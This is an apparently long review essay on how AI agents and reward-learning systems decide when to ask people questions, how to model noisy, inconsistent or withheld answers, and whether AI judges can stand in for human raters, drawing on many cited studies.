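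The best time to ask a question for the sake of the task may not suit the person answering it. Gulati and colleagues cite earlier research showing that the effect of an interruption depends on when it occurs, and that people need time to recover from a badly timed one. A question at the start of a task is probably not very disruptive, because the user is still thinking about the request they just wrote. An hour later, the user may be concentrating on something else when the agent needs an answer.

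### How often coding agents ask

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) covers almost 18,000 sessions in which software developers worked with coding agents, mostly Anthropic's Claude Code. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification in about 3% of turns, where a turn is everything the agent does in response to one message. Users interrupted it in 4.5% of turns and pushed back after another 45.7%, by correcting it, rejecting its work or reporting a failure.

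This doesn't mean the agent should have asked a question in half of all turns, since a report that a program crashes, for example, may have nothing to do with an unclear request. The classifications also came from a language model, and the developers, who had all chosen to publish their sessions, may not be typical. Still, people gave far more corrections than answers, and corrections take attention too, so asking fewer questions doesn't necessarily demand less of the user.

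Anthropic's own usage study, as posted by CFA UK, found instead that Claude Code stops for clarification more often than people interrupt it, and more than twice as often on the most complex tasks. The gap between the two studies surprised Baumann and colleagues, who seem to count only questions asked through a dedicated tool. That may explain the gap, since it would miss a question at the end of an ordinary reply. Many of the stops also had little to do with unclear requests. According to Darwin AI's summary of Anthropic's study, *How much freedom do we give AI agents?*, 35% offered a choice of approaches and only 13% were to clarify something vague.

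People supervise an agent differently as they gain experience. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), The Greek Courier's copy of the Anthropic study, new users interrupt in 5% of turns and experienced users in about 9%. The share of sessions in which users let the agent act without approving each step also rises, from about 20% to over 40%. Experienced users thus seem to prefer to watch and step in rather than answer a stream of requests.

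Too many requests can also make the answers worse. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of the prompts asking whether the agent could run a command. Most of those commands were probably harmless, so the figure proves little alone. But in an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, the company replaced one prompt per session with a request to approve a clearly dangerous command. Testers rejected about 17% of these commands when the request came early in a session, and about 5% when it came after 50 or more other prompts. The testers weren't working on their own projects, and Anthropic was making the case for replacing such prompts with an automated check. Even so, the drop suggests that unnecessary questions can make later answers less reliable.

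Users examine plans more carefully than commands, and they reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. In SWE-chat, presenting a finished plan made up only 0.1% of the agent's tool use but was its last step in 14.7% of interrupted turns. Asking users about a whole plan may therefore use their attention better than asking about each step, and the question comes before the agent has done the work.

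### Training agents to weigh the cost

A designer can tell an agent the price of a question and train it to respond to that price. Berant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play*, did this with a model of 9 billion parameters. Faced with an ambiguous question, the model could guess what the user meant, answer several interpretations at once, or ask. Its reward was

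accuracy − α × (questions asked) − β × (words in the answer),

with accuracy on a scale from 0 to 100. If a question would raise expected accuracy by 15 points, the model should ask it when α is 2 but not when α is 20.

The researchers simulated many conversations at different prices. For each request and pair of prices, they found the sequence of actions with the highest average reward across everything the user might have meant. They then trained the model on the best conversations that followed that sequence. Averaging over the possible meanings keeps a lucky guess from looking like good judgement.

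On a set of general-knowledge questions, the trained model asked in 55% of conversations when there was no penalty for asking, 43% when α was 2 and 18% when α was 20. It also adjusted sensibly to penalties it hadn't seen in training. Describing the penalty in the instructions was much less reliable. Gemini 2.5 Flash asked more often as the penalty rose, while Gemini 3 Flash asked somewhat less often.

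The trained model was worse at choosing which questions to drop. When raising α from 0 to 20 should have changed whether it asked, it made the right change in 45% of cases on the general-knowledge set and 62% on a set about financial documents. Berant and colleagues supplied the penalties themselves and left it to later work to infer them from users' behaviour.

CIGAsk, a method from Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, has no adjustable price. It rewards a model for three things: a correct final answer, a useful question and a good decision about whether to ask. To score a question, it uses a separate copy of the model that doesn't change during training. If y is the correct answer, the score is

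log P(y | conversation with the user's reply) − log P(y | conversation without it).

A reply that raises the probability of the correct answer from 0.2 to 0.8 scores log 4, or about 1.4, while a reply that only repeats the request scores about zero. The model gains 0.3 for asking about an ambiguous request and loses 0.3 for not asking about one or for asking about a clear request.

On the financial documents, a 7-billion-parameter model trained this way asked questions on 87% of ambiguous requests and 26% of clear ones. Its answers scored 0.795 on a measure of overlap with the correct answer. Before this stage of training, the same model never asked questions and scored 0.581. Without the reward for deciding well, it asked on only 17% of ambiguous requests. Without the score for useful questions, it asked on 76% of them, but its answers after asking were less accurate.

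Asking about 26% of clear requests is a bigger burden than it seems, because only about 16% of the requests in this dataset are ambiguous. In 100 requests, the model would ask about 14 of the 16 ambiguous ones and 22 of the 84 clear ones, so most of the requests it asked about would not need a question. The penalty is the same whether the model asks one unnecessary question or three.

### When the person has to work out the answer

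Almost all of this evidence concerns unclear instructions, where the user usually knows the answer and only has to read the question and type a reply. A person asked how to extend a reward may think for a long time without reaching an answer.

The methods would also handle questions badly when the user has no settled view. CIGAsk needs a correct answer to score a question against, and its simulated user always knows what was meant. The attention measure gives a low value to questions the user can't answer, so an agent trained to minimise it would learn to avoid cases where people have no settled view. In those cases, the agent may need to at least tell the user that it is about to choose for them.

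An answer about a reward can be worth much more than one about a single task. In the earlier example, asking about the laptop raised the coffee robot's expected reward by 0.1 per delivery. If asking subtracts 0.2 from the reward, the question isn't worth asking for one delivery, but over 100 similar deliveries the answer adds 10. A cap on questions per task doesn't account for this difference. An answer about a reward that comes too late for the current task can also still help with the next one.

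*Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (Anand and Saisubramanian, 2024) comes closer to the problem of learned rewards. The robot has a reward for its main task but doesn't know which side effects people object to, such as breaking a vase on the way to its destination. It can ask a person to approve an action, choose the safer of two actions, correct its behaviour or demonstrate a safe action. Each format has a cost and a probability of getting a reply, and the robot considers both, along with how much it expects to learn.

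In four simulated tasks, this method avoided side effects about as well as the alternatives or better. The robot learned quickly from corrections, but someone had to watch it constantly, while approvals generally took many more answers. Combining formats usually helped, and a method that only counts questions can't account for this benefit. But Anand and Saisubramanian assume that the robot already knows each format's cost, that this cost never changes with the time or the situation, and that any reply is immediate and accurate.

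## Noisy, inconsistent and withheld answers

When a coffee robot asks its owner to choose between two paths, the owner may click the wrong button, choose differently tomorrow or decline to choose. To learn from these replies, the robot needs an answer model, which is the assumed probability of each reply given the reward the owner has in mind.

### The standard answer model

Most methods assume that people usually choose the better option and make fewer mistakes when it is much better. If options A and B have rewards R(A) and R(B), the probability of choosing A is

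P(A) = exp(βR(A)) / [exp(βR(A)) + exp(βR(B))].

β is the rationality parameter. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) explain in *B-Pref* that a person with a β of 0 chooses at random, and approaches always picking the better option as β grows without limit. With a β of 1, the person picks the better option 73% of the time when it is ahead by 1 point and 95% of the time when it is ahead by 3.

These errors help show how much better one option is than another. Someone who never makes a mistake picks the better option whether it is slightly or vastly better, so their choice shows only which option they prefer. Someone with a β of 1 is less consistent when the difference in reward is small, so repeated choices also show its size. But the choices depend only on the product of β and the reward, so a careful person with mild preferences and a careless one with strong preferences can give identical answers.

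### Repeating a question

Suppose two candidates predict opposite answers to every question, and each answer independently matches the right candidate with probability p, which is above one half. After n answers, the agent picks the candidate that matched more of them. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far an average strays from its expected value, gives

P(wrong pick) ≤ exp(−2n(p − ½)²).

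Setting the right-hand side to 5% gives n = ln 20 / [2(p − ½)²]. This bound is conservative, so the table also shows roughly how many answers the agent needs. The last column is for an agent that knows p and stops once one candidate leads by 2, 3 or 8 answers respectively.

| How often an answer is right | Hoeffding's bound | Answers really needed | Average when stopping early |
|---|---|---|---|
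| 90% | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| 80% | 17 | 7 | 5 |
| 60% | 150 | 67 | 37 |

By any of these counts, a fall in accuracy from 80% to 60% multiplies the work by seven to ten. A single answer that is right only 60% of the time may also be too weak to change a decision.

### Errors that repetition does not remove

The calculation assumes that the answers are independent. An owner who hears the same question 17 times will probably remember the first reply and repeat it, so the 17 replies may give little more information than one.

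Asking more people doesn't help if most of them make the same mistake. Suppose a misleading camera angle makes 60% of viewers choose the wrong path. By Hoeffding's inequality, after 150 answers the agent picks the wrong candidate with a probability of at least 95%, and further answers make it more certain of that choice.

People who are still finding out what they like make another kind of lasting error. Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019), in *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, model a robot that helps someone try out options, such as ways of arranging a desk. In each round the person requests an option, the robot carries out that option or a different one, and the person sees how good it was. If the person already knows what they like and makes only occasional mistakes, the robot can follow their most frequent request, and its expected total loss will stay below a fixed limit however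 many rounds there are.

A person may request whatever has worked best so far. After one unlucky experience with a good option, they may stop asking for it, and a robot that follows the most frequent request won't try it again. Chan and colleagues prove that the person and the robot can get stuck with the worse option forever. They propose that the robot try every option from time to time, at a decreasing rate, so that the person gets a fair impression of each. Query methods carry the same risk, because a hundred consistent answers about an unfamiliar option may all reflect one early impression.

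### What an abstention can mean

An abstention is a reply that declines to choose, such as "I can't tell". Researchers often discard these replies or count each one as half a vote for each option. In *Indecision Modeling*, McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020) found that both methods can distort the result. They asked people 15 questions about which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney, given each patient's age, alcohol consumption and number of young dependents. One group of 60 had to choose a patient, while another group of 62 could ask for a coin flip instead.

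The group that had to choose gave 83% of its votes to the more popular patient in each pair. The other group asked for a coin flip in 30% of its answers. Discarding those answers puts support for the more popular patient at 89%, and splitting them equally puts it at 77%. If the groups were otherwise alike, about 71% of the coin-flip answers would have gone to the more popular patient in a forced choice. Many of the people who asked for a coin flip therefore did have a preference between the patients.

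McElfresh and colleagues list several possible reasons. The options may seem equally good, or both may be too bad or too attractive to choose between. Each may be better in a different respect. In moral cases, people may not want to be responsible for the decision. An agent should draw different conclusions depending on the reason:

| Reason | Example | What the robot should infer |
|---|---|---|
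| Indifference | Both paths suit the owner equally well | The rewards are close, so candidates that predict a large gap become less likely |
| Ignorance | The owner can't see whether the cup clears the laptop | Nothing about the reward yet; it should supply the missing fact or ask about a clearer case |
| A bad pair of options | The two clips show nothing worth comparing | Very little; it should ask about another pair |
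| Refusal of both | Both paths would spill the coffee | Both rewards are low, so it should take neither path |

The owner may also have no settled view, in which case a clearer picture won't necessarily produce one.

A robot that misinterprets a reply can miss information that would decide between the candidates. Suppose there are two equally likely candidates, one that scores both paths at 3 and one that scores both at −3, and the owner replies "neither". If the robot takes this as indifference, it learns nothing, because both candidates predict a tie. One of McElfresh and colleagues' models instead treats the reply as a refusal. In that model, the probability of choosing each path is proportional to the exponential of its reward, and the probability of declining is proportional to the exponential of a fixed threshold. With a threshold of 0, "neither" has a probability of 2% under the first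 candidate and 91% under the second, so the reply raises the second candidate's probability from 50% to 97%.

Separate buttons for "both are fine", "neither is acceptable" and "I can't tell" would remove much of the guesswork.

### How benchmarks simulate imperfect people

*B-Pref* tests learning algorithms on simulated robot tasks, using programs that know the true reward in place of people. One program always prefers the clip with the higher total reward. The others each depart from this in one way:

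- The skipping program gives no answer if both clips score below a threshold.
- The tying program calls the clips equal if their scores differ by less than a threshold.
- The mistaken program reverses 10% of its answers, however large the gap.
- The noisy program follows the standard answer model with a β of 1.
- The short-sighted program gives more weight to the end of each clip.

Both thresholds are a tenth of the agent's current average reward over a clip of that length, so the programs become harder to satisfy as the agent improves.

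Two algorithms performed fairly well with skips and ties but often did badly with the programs that gave mistaken or noisy answers. On a difficult walking task for a four-legged robot, skips and ties produced better results than perfect answers to every question. A forced choice between two nearly equal clips may make a trivial difference look important. On the same task, asking about the most uncertain pairs led to more ties than asking about random pairs, but the agent still performed better.

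These experiments leave out most of what an abstention can mean. The skipping program in effect rates both clips as bad, but the algorithms discard the pair and lose that information. The programs also have access to the reward, so they never abstain because they can't tell which clip is better. *RIME* (2024), a later method for learning from noisy preferences, uses the same definitions of skipped and tied answers.

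### Finding a boundary from abstentions

If people abstain mainly on close calls, their abstentions can show where the boundary lies between acceptable and unacceptable cases. Yan, Chaudhuri and Javidi (2016), in *Active Learning from Imperfect Labelers*, study a person who may answer wrongly or abstain, and who never abstains less often as a case gets closer to the boundary. Applied to the coffee robot's 1,000 paths, where the owner objects to every path up to some cut-off, their method works like this:

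1. Ask repeatedly about paths 250, 500 and 750.
2. If the owner abstains significantly more often at 500 than at 250, the cut-off must be closer to 500, so drop the first quarter of the paths. If the owner abstains significantly more often at 500 than at 750, drop the last quarter.
3. Test the answers too. If the owner objects to path 250 significantly more often than they accept it, drop the first quarter. If they accept path 750 significantly more often than they object to it, drop the last.
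4. As soon as any of these tests succeeds, repeat the procedure on the remaining paths.

The robot doesn't need to know in advance how often the owner errs or abstains.

Abstentions can greatly reduce the number of questions needed to locate the boundary. Suppose the range of cases runs from 0 to 1, and that at distance Δ from the boundary, the person answers with probability Δᵃ and their answers beat a coin flip by a margin proportional to Δᵇ. Locating the boundary to within ε can take about (1/ε)ᵃ⁺²ᵇ questions using the answers alone, but only about (1/ε)ᵃ using the abstentions. With a = b = 1 and ε = 0.01, that is a million questions against a hundred, ignoring constants and logarithms. The robot could locate the boundary from the abstentions alone and ignore what the owner says about individual paths.

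This gain disappears if the abstention rate is flat near the boundary. In one of the paper's examples, the boundary is at 0.3 and the person abstains 68% of the time everywhere between 0.2 and 0.4. The agent can't use abstentions within that range to locate the boundary, so it has to rely on the error-prone answers.

Yan and colleagues also compare a person who guesses when unsure with one who abstains in the same cases. In the example above, guessing raises the number of questions from about 100 to about 10,000. They say this is because wrong labels can mislead the agent and abstentions never do. But the claim about abstentions depends on their assumption about when people abstain. If a shelf hides the paths closest to the laptop and the owner abstains on those paths, the robot will look for the cut-off behind the shelf.

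Sometimes the agent should abstain. In Zhu and Nowak (2022), *Efficient Active Learning with Abstention*, the learner estimates a range for the probability that a person will answer "yes" in each case. If the whole range lies close to one half, the learner stops asking about the case and gives no verdict. Because it skips these near-ties, the number of questions it needs grows only as a power of log(1/ε), however noisy the answers are. The guarantee counts each abstention as slightly better than a random guess, so it doesn't ensure a correct verdict on the hard cases.

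### Telling people what to look at

A person may answer badly because they are attending to the wrong thing. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker and colleagues build attention into the answer model by giving each feature its own rationality parameter:

P(A) = exp(Σᵢ βᵢwᵢφᵢ(A)) / [exp(Σᵢ βᵢwᵢφᵢ(A)) + exp(Σᵢ βᵢwᵢφᵢ(B))].

Here φᵢ(A) is the amount of feature i in movement A, wᵢ is how much the person cares about that feature, and βᵢ is how much attention they pay to it in this comparison. If βᵢ is zero, the answer provides no evidence about wᵢ. The robot normally assumes that the person pays equal attention to every feature. When it asks them to focus on the distance to the laptop, it sets βᵢ to zero for every other feature.

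The robot corrects its starting beliefs by discarding what the demonstrations implied about the features they neglected, so its bell curve over the weights wᵢ becomes flat for those features. Most of the remaining uncertainty is then about the neglected features, so the robot asks about them when it chooses questions by information gain.

The simulations covered two scenes, one with a coffee cup and one with a sharp utensil near a stove. Each scene had four relevant features, and the researchers tested all 20 combinations across the two scenes in which one or two were neglected. The average gain from the corrected beliefs was 13% after five questions and 11.3% after ten. The largest gain, 30.8%, came after four questions in the stove scene, when the demonstrations had neglected both the distance to a person and whether the utensil pointed at them. If the robot mistook a well-taught feature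 for a neglected one, it discarded good information and began at a disadvantage.

In the user study, 12 participants answered ten questions on each of two tasks under four conditions, with and without corrected beliefs and explanations. A simulated demonstrator supplied the faulty teaching, so everyone started with the same robot. The corrected beliefs and the explanations helped about equally, and using both helped most. Explanations made the questions easier to answer and their purpose clearer, and reduced reported workload from about 25 to 17 on a 100-point scale. But participants didn't feel significantly better able to teach the robot what it needed to learn, and they showed no significant preference for the versions with explanations.

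Answering questions was also far less physically demanding than guiding the robot's arm by hand. It scored 3.8 for physical demand, against 31.7 from a separate group of 12 who guided the arm. Mental effort did not clearly differ. In another test, a real arm carried a knife through a kitchen with a cat on the counter. When the demonstrations had neglected the distance to the cat, the standard method still moved the knife much closer to the cat after ten questions than the new method did.

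### Whether explanations steer the answer

The study doesn't establish whether an explanation changes what people say they want. The experimenters told participants to keep the cup away from the laptop, so a reminder to look at the laptop helped them apply a goal they already had. An owner who has never thought about the laptop might take the same reminder as a hint that it matters.

In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence that a question can influence the answer. They taught people the scoring rules of a delivery game and asked them to choose between pairs of clips. A person can judge a clip by the points it earns or by the quality of its decisions. These criteria can conflict, as when a vehicle collects a coin instead of heading for a more valuable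 destination.

Displaying either measure beside the clips shifted people's choices towards it, although nobody had told them to use it. Training people to apply a measure had the same effect. Changing only the wording of the question had a weaker effect. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" shifted choices towards points by a small but significant amount, with nine people in each group, while "Which path reflects better decision-making?" had no significant effect. In a version of the game with an element of chance, a question designed to favour a different measure significantly shifted people towards judging decisions.

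Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues regard this influence as useful because it can bring people's answers closer to what the algorithm assumes. In most of their tests, the algorithm then learned a better reward. They describe the influence as changing only how people express a fixed reward. That is reasonable when the experimenters have just taught everyone the scoring rules, but less clearly so for a person without a settled view, whose preference may form in response to the question.

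An agent could test for steering by asking some questions with an explanation and similar ones without. It could also mention a feature it believes is irrelevant and see whether people start to care about it.

### When the answer model is wrong

An explanation can also mislead the robot if people ignore it. Suppose path A is further from the laptop than path B but tilts the cup. The robot asks the owner to consider only the laptop, but the owner chooses B to keep the cup upright. Because the robot has set the attention on tilt to zero, it infers that the owner likes the cup to be near the laptop. This kind of mismatch is plausible, since one participant in Merker and colleagues' study said they liked balancing the features themselves.

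Overestimating people's accuracy is more dangerous than underestimating it. Suppose an agent choosing between two candidates believes answers are right 90% of the time, when the true figure is 60%. It stops as soon as one candidate leads by two answers, when it is 99% confident in its choice but right only 69% of the time. If it believed the figure was 60% when it was really 90%, it would wait for a lead of eight and ask about ten questions where two or three would do, but it would almost always choose correctly.

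People can also depart from the standard model in systematic ways. *Human irrationality* (2021) found that wrongly assuming the standard model harmed reward learning much more than the irrational behaviour itself did. In its example, a short-sighted person heads for a small reward nearby because they can't see a larger one further away. A robot that assumes they considered both will infer that the nearby reward is worth almost as much as the distant one. It avoids this mistake if it models the person as short-sighted.

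How accurate the model has to be is disputed within a single paper. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, study rewards learned from demonstrations. They prove that, when actions vary continuously, an arbitrarily small error in the model of the person can produce a very large error in the reward. But the proof relies on a contrived person whose behaviour differs from the model at the observed actions. Under a further condition, they show that

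expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average error in the model of the person,

where c measures how sharply the probability of a person's behaviour falls as the reward moves away from the best-fitting one. Halving the error in the model then halves the bound.

This reassurance doesn't extend to rival candidates. If two rewards explain the data equally well, the probability doesn't decrease between them as the condition requires, so no positive c exists. Hong and colleagues explicitly assume that the data identify a single best reward, because they treat ambiguity as a separate problem. Their result is more relevant after queries have separated the candidates.

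### Choosing which person to ask

When several people are available, an agent can choose a person as well as a question. In *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (2023), the agent knows each person's β in advance and uses it to decide whom to ask. *Active teacher selection for reward learning* (2023) has the agent estimate β and weigh how informative a person's answers are against the cost of asking that person. By Hoeffding's bound, 17 answers from someone who is right 80% of the time are together as reliable as 150 from someone who is right 60% of the time. The more accurate person is therefore the better choice even if each of their answers costs eight times as much.

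β describes how consistently a person follows some reward, so someone with a high β can still give bad answers. A person who always overlooks the laptop is perfectly consistent. If the agent estimates β from consistency alone, it may rely most on the person who is most consistently mistaken. Two consistent people may also disagree because they want different things, and a model that uses the same reward for everyone would treat one of them as mistaken. Test questions with known answers can reveal a misconception, but they have to come from familiar cases, where the person may not make the mistake.

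## Whether AI judges can answer instead

An AI judge is a model, usually a language model, that answers queries in place of a person. It costs little and replies within seconds, so it can answer far more questions than the owner of a coffee robot would be willing to. In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 182.7 million comparisons from 21 models. One person would need 23 years without a break to make that many at four seconds each, the pace of the people who taught a simulated robot to do backflips.

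On some tasks, AI judges agree with people about as well as people agree with each other. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), an expert and a language model classified the same 320 chatbot replies to users who disagreed with the chatbot, and a second expert classified 100 of them. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the model and the first expert scored 0.52 on what happened to the disputed claim, and the two experts scored 0.54.

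A language model may also have information that the agent's training left out. Plenty of text explains what coins are for in platform games, so a judge trained on such text might well choose the clip in which the CoinRun agent takes the coin.

### Sending people only the hard items

Several methods let a judge answer most queries and save people's time for those it probably gets wrong. Miranda and colleagues divide the work this way in *Hybrid Preferences* (2024). Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, give a detailed version:

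1. GPT-4o labels every comparison, following written instructions.
2. A reward model trains on those labels and then scores the same comparisons.
3. Where it scores GPT-4o's choice far above the alternative, the method keeps the label. Where it scores the choice far below, the method reverses the label. People label comparisons next to the reversed ones, where the scores also conflict with GPT-4o's choice but less strongly.
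4. A new reward model trains on the human labels and the most trusted AI labels, and the cycle repeats.

On comparisons of chatbot replies, GPT-4o agreed with the human labels 74.7% of the time. After people had labelled 6% of the data, the reward model reached 89.6%. On summaries, having people label 7% of the data raised accuracy from 78.8% to 88.0%. Most of the improvement came from choosing which items people labelled. Each human label on a chosen item improved accuracy 15.9 times as much as one on a random item for the replies, and 5.3 times as much for the summaries. Five rounds with no human labels barely improved accuracy.

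Models trained on the resulting data had slightly higher win rates than models trained on human labels alone, at 58.1% against 55.7% on the replies. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the removal of noisy human labels. But another AI judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, picked the winners, and it may share some of GPT-4o's preferences.

The method finds mistakes that are inconsistent with GPT-4o's other labels. If GPT-4o made the same mistake consistently, the reward model would learn it as a strong pattern, and the wrong labels would end up among the most trusted. Xu and colleagues ask people about a sample of the trusted labels, but the sample is less than 0.1% of the data. It could reveal that GPT-4o misunderstands the task in general, but probably not that it misjudges one rare situation.

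Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, look for mistakes by comparing models. A small model predicts with probability p that a given person will prefer response A, and three larger models give an average prediction of μ. The expected error of the small model's label is

s = μ(1 − p)² + (1 − μ)p².

If the small model predicts 0.9, the expected error s is 0.49 when the larger models average 0.4, and 0.09 when they also average 0.9. The method sends people the comparisons with the largest expected errors, and can give extra weight to people whose preferences the model predicts badly. In tests that used synthetic preferences instead of real people, simulated human labels on 20% of comparisons closed 75–86% of the gap between training on AI labels alone and training on correct labels throughout. The formula gives a low score to any mistake that all four models make.

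Other methods rely on confidence. *HyPAC* (2026) sends uncertain items to more accurate annotators, and *AURA* (2026) estimates the probability that a judge's verdict matches a person's. *Trust or Escalate* (2024) lets a judge answer only when it is confident enough to guarantee a chosen level of agreement with people. On one set of chatbot comparisons, this method guaranteed over 80% agreement while the judge answered almost 80% of the items. The items left unanswered may include most of the questions a query method should ask.

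### Why overall agreement is the wrong measure

Designers usually choose a judge by how often it agrees with people across a whole test set. But a query method concentrates on the cases where its candidates disagree, which may be a small and unusual part of that set.

Suppose 5% of items are contested, meaning that informed people answer them differently, and count a judge as right when it matches the majority. Judge A is right on 98% of ordinary items and 50% of contested ones. Its overall score is 0.95 × 98% + 0.05 × 50% = 95.6%. If the agent asks only about contested items, this judge is no better than a coin flip. Judge B would be far more useful there, but a designer who compared overall scores would reject it:

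| Judge | Ordinary items | Contested items | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 98% | 50% | 95.6% |
| B | 94% | 80% | 93.3% |

A bigger test set is an inefficient remedy. Among 400 random items, only about 20 would be contested, which is too few to distinguish a judge that is right half the time from one that is right 70% of the time. The designer needs to pick contested items on purpose and report the judge's score on them separately.

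Candidate rewards can also disagree about a case on which people agree. Nearly everyone who knows CoinRun would say the agent should take a coin it passes, even though "get the coin" and "go right" conflict there. An AI judge could be reliable on such a query but unreliable on the value of the *Mona Lisa*. The designer therefore has to measure its accuracy on the queries the agent asks, and separately on those that divide people.

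### A judge as one more candidate

If an AI judge learned from the same data as the agent, its accuracy on familiar cases is little evidence of its accuracy on these queries. A reward model trained only on CoinRun levels with the coin at the wall may score a clip of the agent running past the coin higher than one of it taking the coin, whether or not the person wants the coin. Its verdict would then be no evidence about which reward is right, just as more training levels of the same kind would be none. The judge is another candidate extension of the learned reward, and an agent that treated its answers as a reliable person's would soon be almost certain of "go right".

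Most language models have learned from far more than the agent's data, so they fall somewhere between this extreme and an independent witness. Adding more judges helps less than their number suggests, because they tend to make the same mistakes. If the average correlation between the errors of n judges is ρ, they provide about as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A hundred people had labelled each item, and the majority supplied the right answer. The nine judges were worth 2.18 independent ones. When all nine agreed, they matched the majority 90.9% of the time, although nine independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never be unanimously wrong.

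More capable judges can be less independent of each other. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) found in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* that GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were 91–93% accurate on one benchmark, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three together provided about as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. An agent that treated them as independent would multiply the odds in favour of a candidate by about 1,500 after a unanimous verdict for it, but the correct factor would be only 11.5 if the judges always made the same errors. On a set of safety comparisons, their average accuracy fell to 71% and the correlation was 0.60.

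Panels still have some value. *SynthAVE* (2026) found that 21 judge configurations were equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes, but together they did better than any one of them. Kohli's panel did no better than its best member. Hossain and colleagues got the most independent information by mixing leading models with smaller open ones, whose errors were nearly unrelated to the leading models' errors. But none of these studies tests whether a panel can tell apart two extensions that its members' training never distinguished.

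### When several answers are defensible

Scoring a judge by whether it matches the majority is misleading when people think more than one answer is reasonable. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, call this situation rating indeterminacy. They contrast forced choice, where each rater must pick one answer, with response sets, where raters mark every answer they consider reasonable.

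Suppose 40% of raters think a comment is definitely toxic, and 60% think that "toxic" and "not toxic" are both reasonable. If everyone in the second group picks "not toxic" when forced to choose, "not toxic" becomes the official answer with 60% of the votes. An AI judge that answered "toxic" would then be marked wrong, even though every rater accepts that answer and 40% reject the official one.

In the paper's model, θ is the share of raters who hold each response set, E describes how often they make slips, and F describes how they choose one answer from a set. The forced choices then have the distribution

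O = F(Eθ).

The same votes can come from very different views. A 40–60 split would also arise if 60% of raters thought the comment was definitely not toxic. Recovering θ therefore requires either knowing how people choose when several answers seem reasonable to them or asking them for response sets.

Guerdan and colleagues compared five commercial models as judges of toxicity. Standard validation selected a model that performed 34% worse than the one selected when they allowed for several reasonable answers. A designer could therefore test judges on the right items and still pick a poor one, because the official answers to those items are misleading.

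AI judges also tend to take sides where people are divided. In *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025) assembled about 900 questions with two defensible answers, including moral dilemmas, matters of taste and unsolved scientific problems. Where they had human votes, they mostly kept questions on which no answer had more than 70% support. The five language models they tested were fairly neutral when answering the questions directly. The models were much more likely to favour one side when they compared or scored short arguments for each side, or took part in debates, even though the instructions always offered a neutral option.

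Some of this may be reasonable, because the researchers told the judges to consider qualities such as accuracy and depth, and one argument can be better than another even when the question has no settled answer. When the researchers replaced the arguments with a bare "yes" or "no", GPT-4o became extremely neutral. But an agent that treats a verdict as evidence about what people want could mistake a well-written argument for a popular one. A model that gives balanced answers in conversation may still favor one side as a judge.

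### Comparing judges with individual people

Some studies have reported that AI judges do better than people on contested items. In *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, He, Shan and colleagues (2026) show how the comparison can produce this result by itself. They reanalysed three software-engineering benchmarks, comprising 1,163 code summaries, 400 descriptions of code changes, and 124 code samples rated for readability. Three to nine people had rated each item.

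The usual test of an AI judge compares its ratings with the median human rating, and compares people's ratings with each other. This favours the judge, because a median smooths out individual quirks and is easier to match than another person's rating. A fairer test compares each person's ratings with the median of everyone else's.

This changed the result for contested ratings of how well a description explains the reason for a code change. On the same kind of scale, where 1 is perfect agreement, GPT-4 scored 0.63 against the median rating, while people scored 0.40 against each other. The held-out people scored 0.57, and GPT-4's lead over them was no longer significant.

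Another problem is that researchers select contested items by finding those on which certain raters disagreed. Those raters are bound to agree poorly on these items, while a judge who played no part in the selection has no such handicap. To measure the effect, the researchers put a human rater in the judge's place and used disagreement between the other two raters to define the contested code summaries. That rater "beat" the other two by 0.48 on summaries of Java code and 0.39 on Python. GPT-4-turbo led by only 0.26 and 0.30 on the same test.

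In the study, AI judges did about as well as individual people on some contested items. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scored 0.35 on contested ratings of what a code change does and 0.56 on ratings of why, while the held-out people scored 0.34 and 0.57. But matching one person is a low standard when people agree so poorly with each other. Across whole benchmarks, newer models did not consistently improve on the judges in the original studies.

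Judges also did worse than people on many items where people agreed. Part of that gap arises because the researchers selected items whose human ratings matched. But when they selected items using only the other raters' ratings, GPT-4 still did significantly worse than a held-out person on descriptions of code changes. A designer who sends only contested items to people therefore can't assume that the judge will handle the rest as well as a person would.

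### Agreeing on the facts and differing on the priorities

*JudgeProfile* helps explain what judges disagree about. Across 50,013 pairs of responses, Cao and colleagues asked 21 models which response was better overall and which had more of each of 87 attributes, such as detail or clarity. On the 11,524 pairs that divided the models most, two models agreed on the better response 49.8% of the time, but they agreed on the attributes 84.3% of the time.

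Seven people showed the same pattern on 21 pairs that had divided the models. They agreed with each other on 57.6% of overall choices and 92.8% of attributes. The human sample was small and the researchers chose the cases by hand, so the exact figures may not hold for other material.

In one example, 19 judges split 8 to 11 on which of two home-workout plans was better. All of them found plan B more specific, and all 18 that gave consistent answers about insight found plan A more insightful, but they differed on which quality mattered more.

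Cao and colleagues model a judge's choice as

P(A is better) = σ(b + Σᵢ wᵢdᵢ),

where dᵢ records which response has more of attribute i, wᵢ is the importance of that attribute, b is a constant and σ converts the total into a probability. This resembles a reward made of weighted features, and suggests a way to divide the work. A judge can describe how two options differ, and people can supply the weights.

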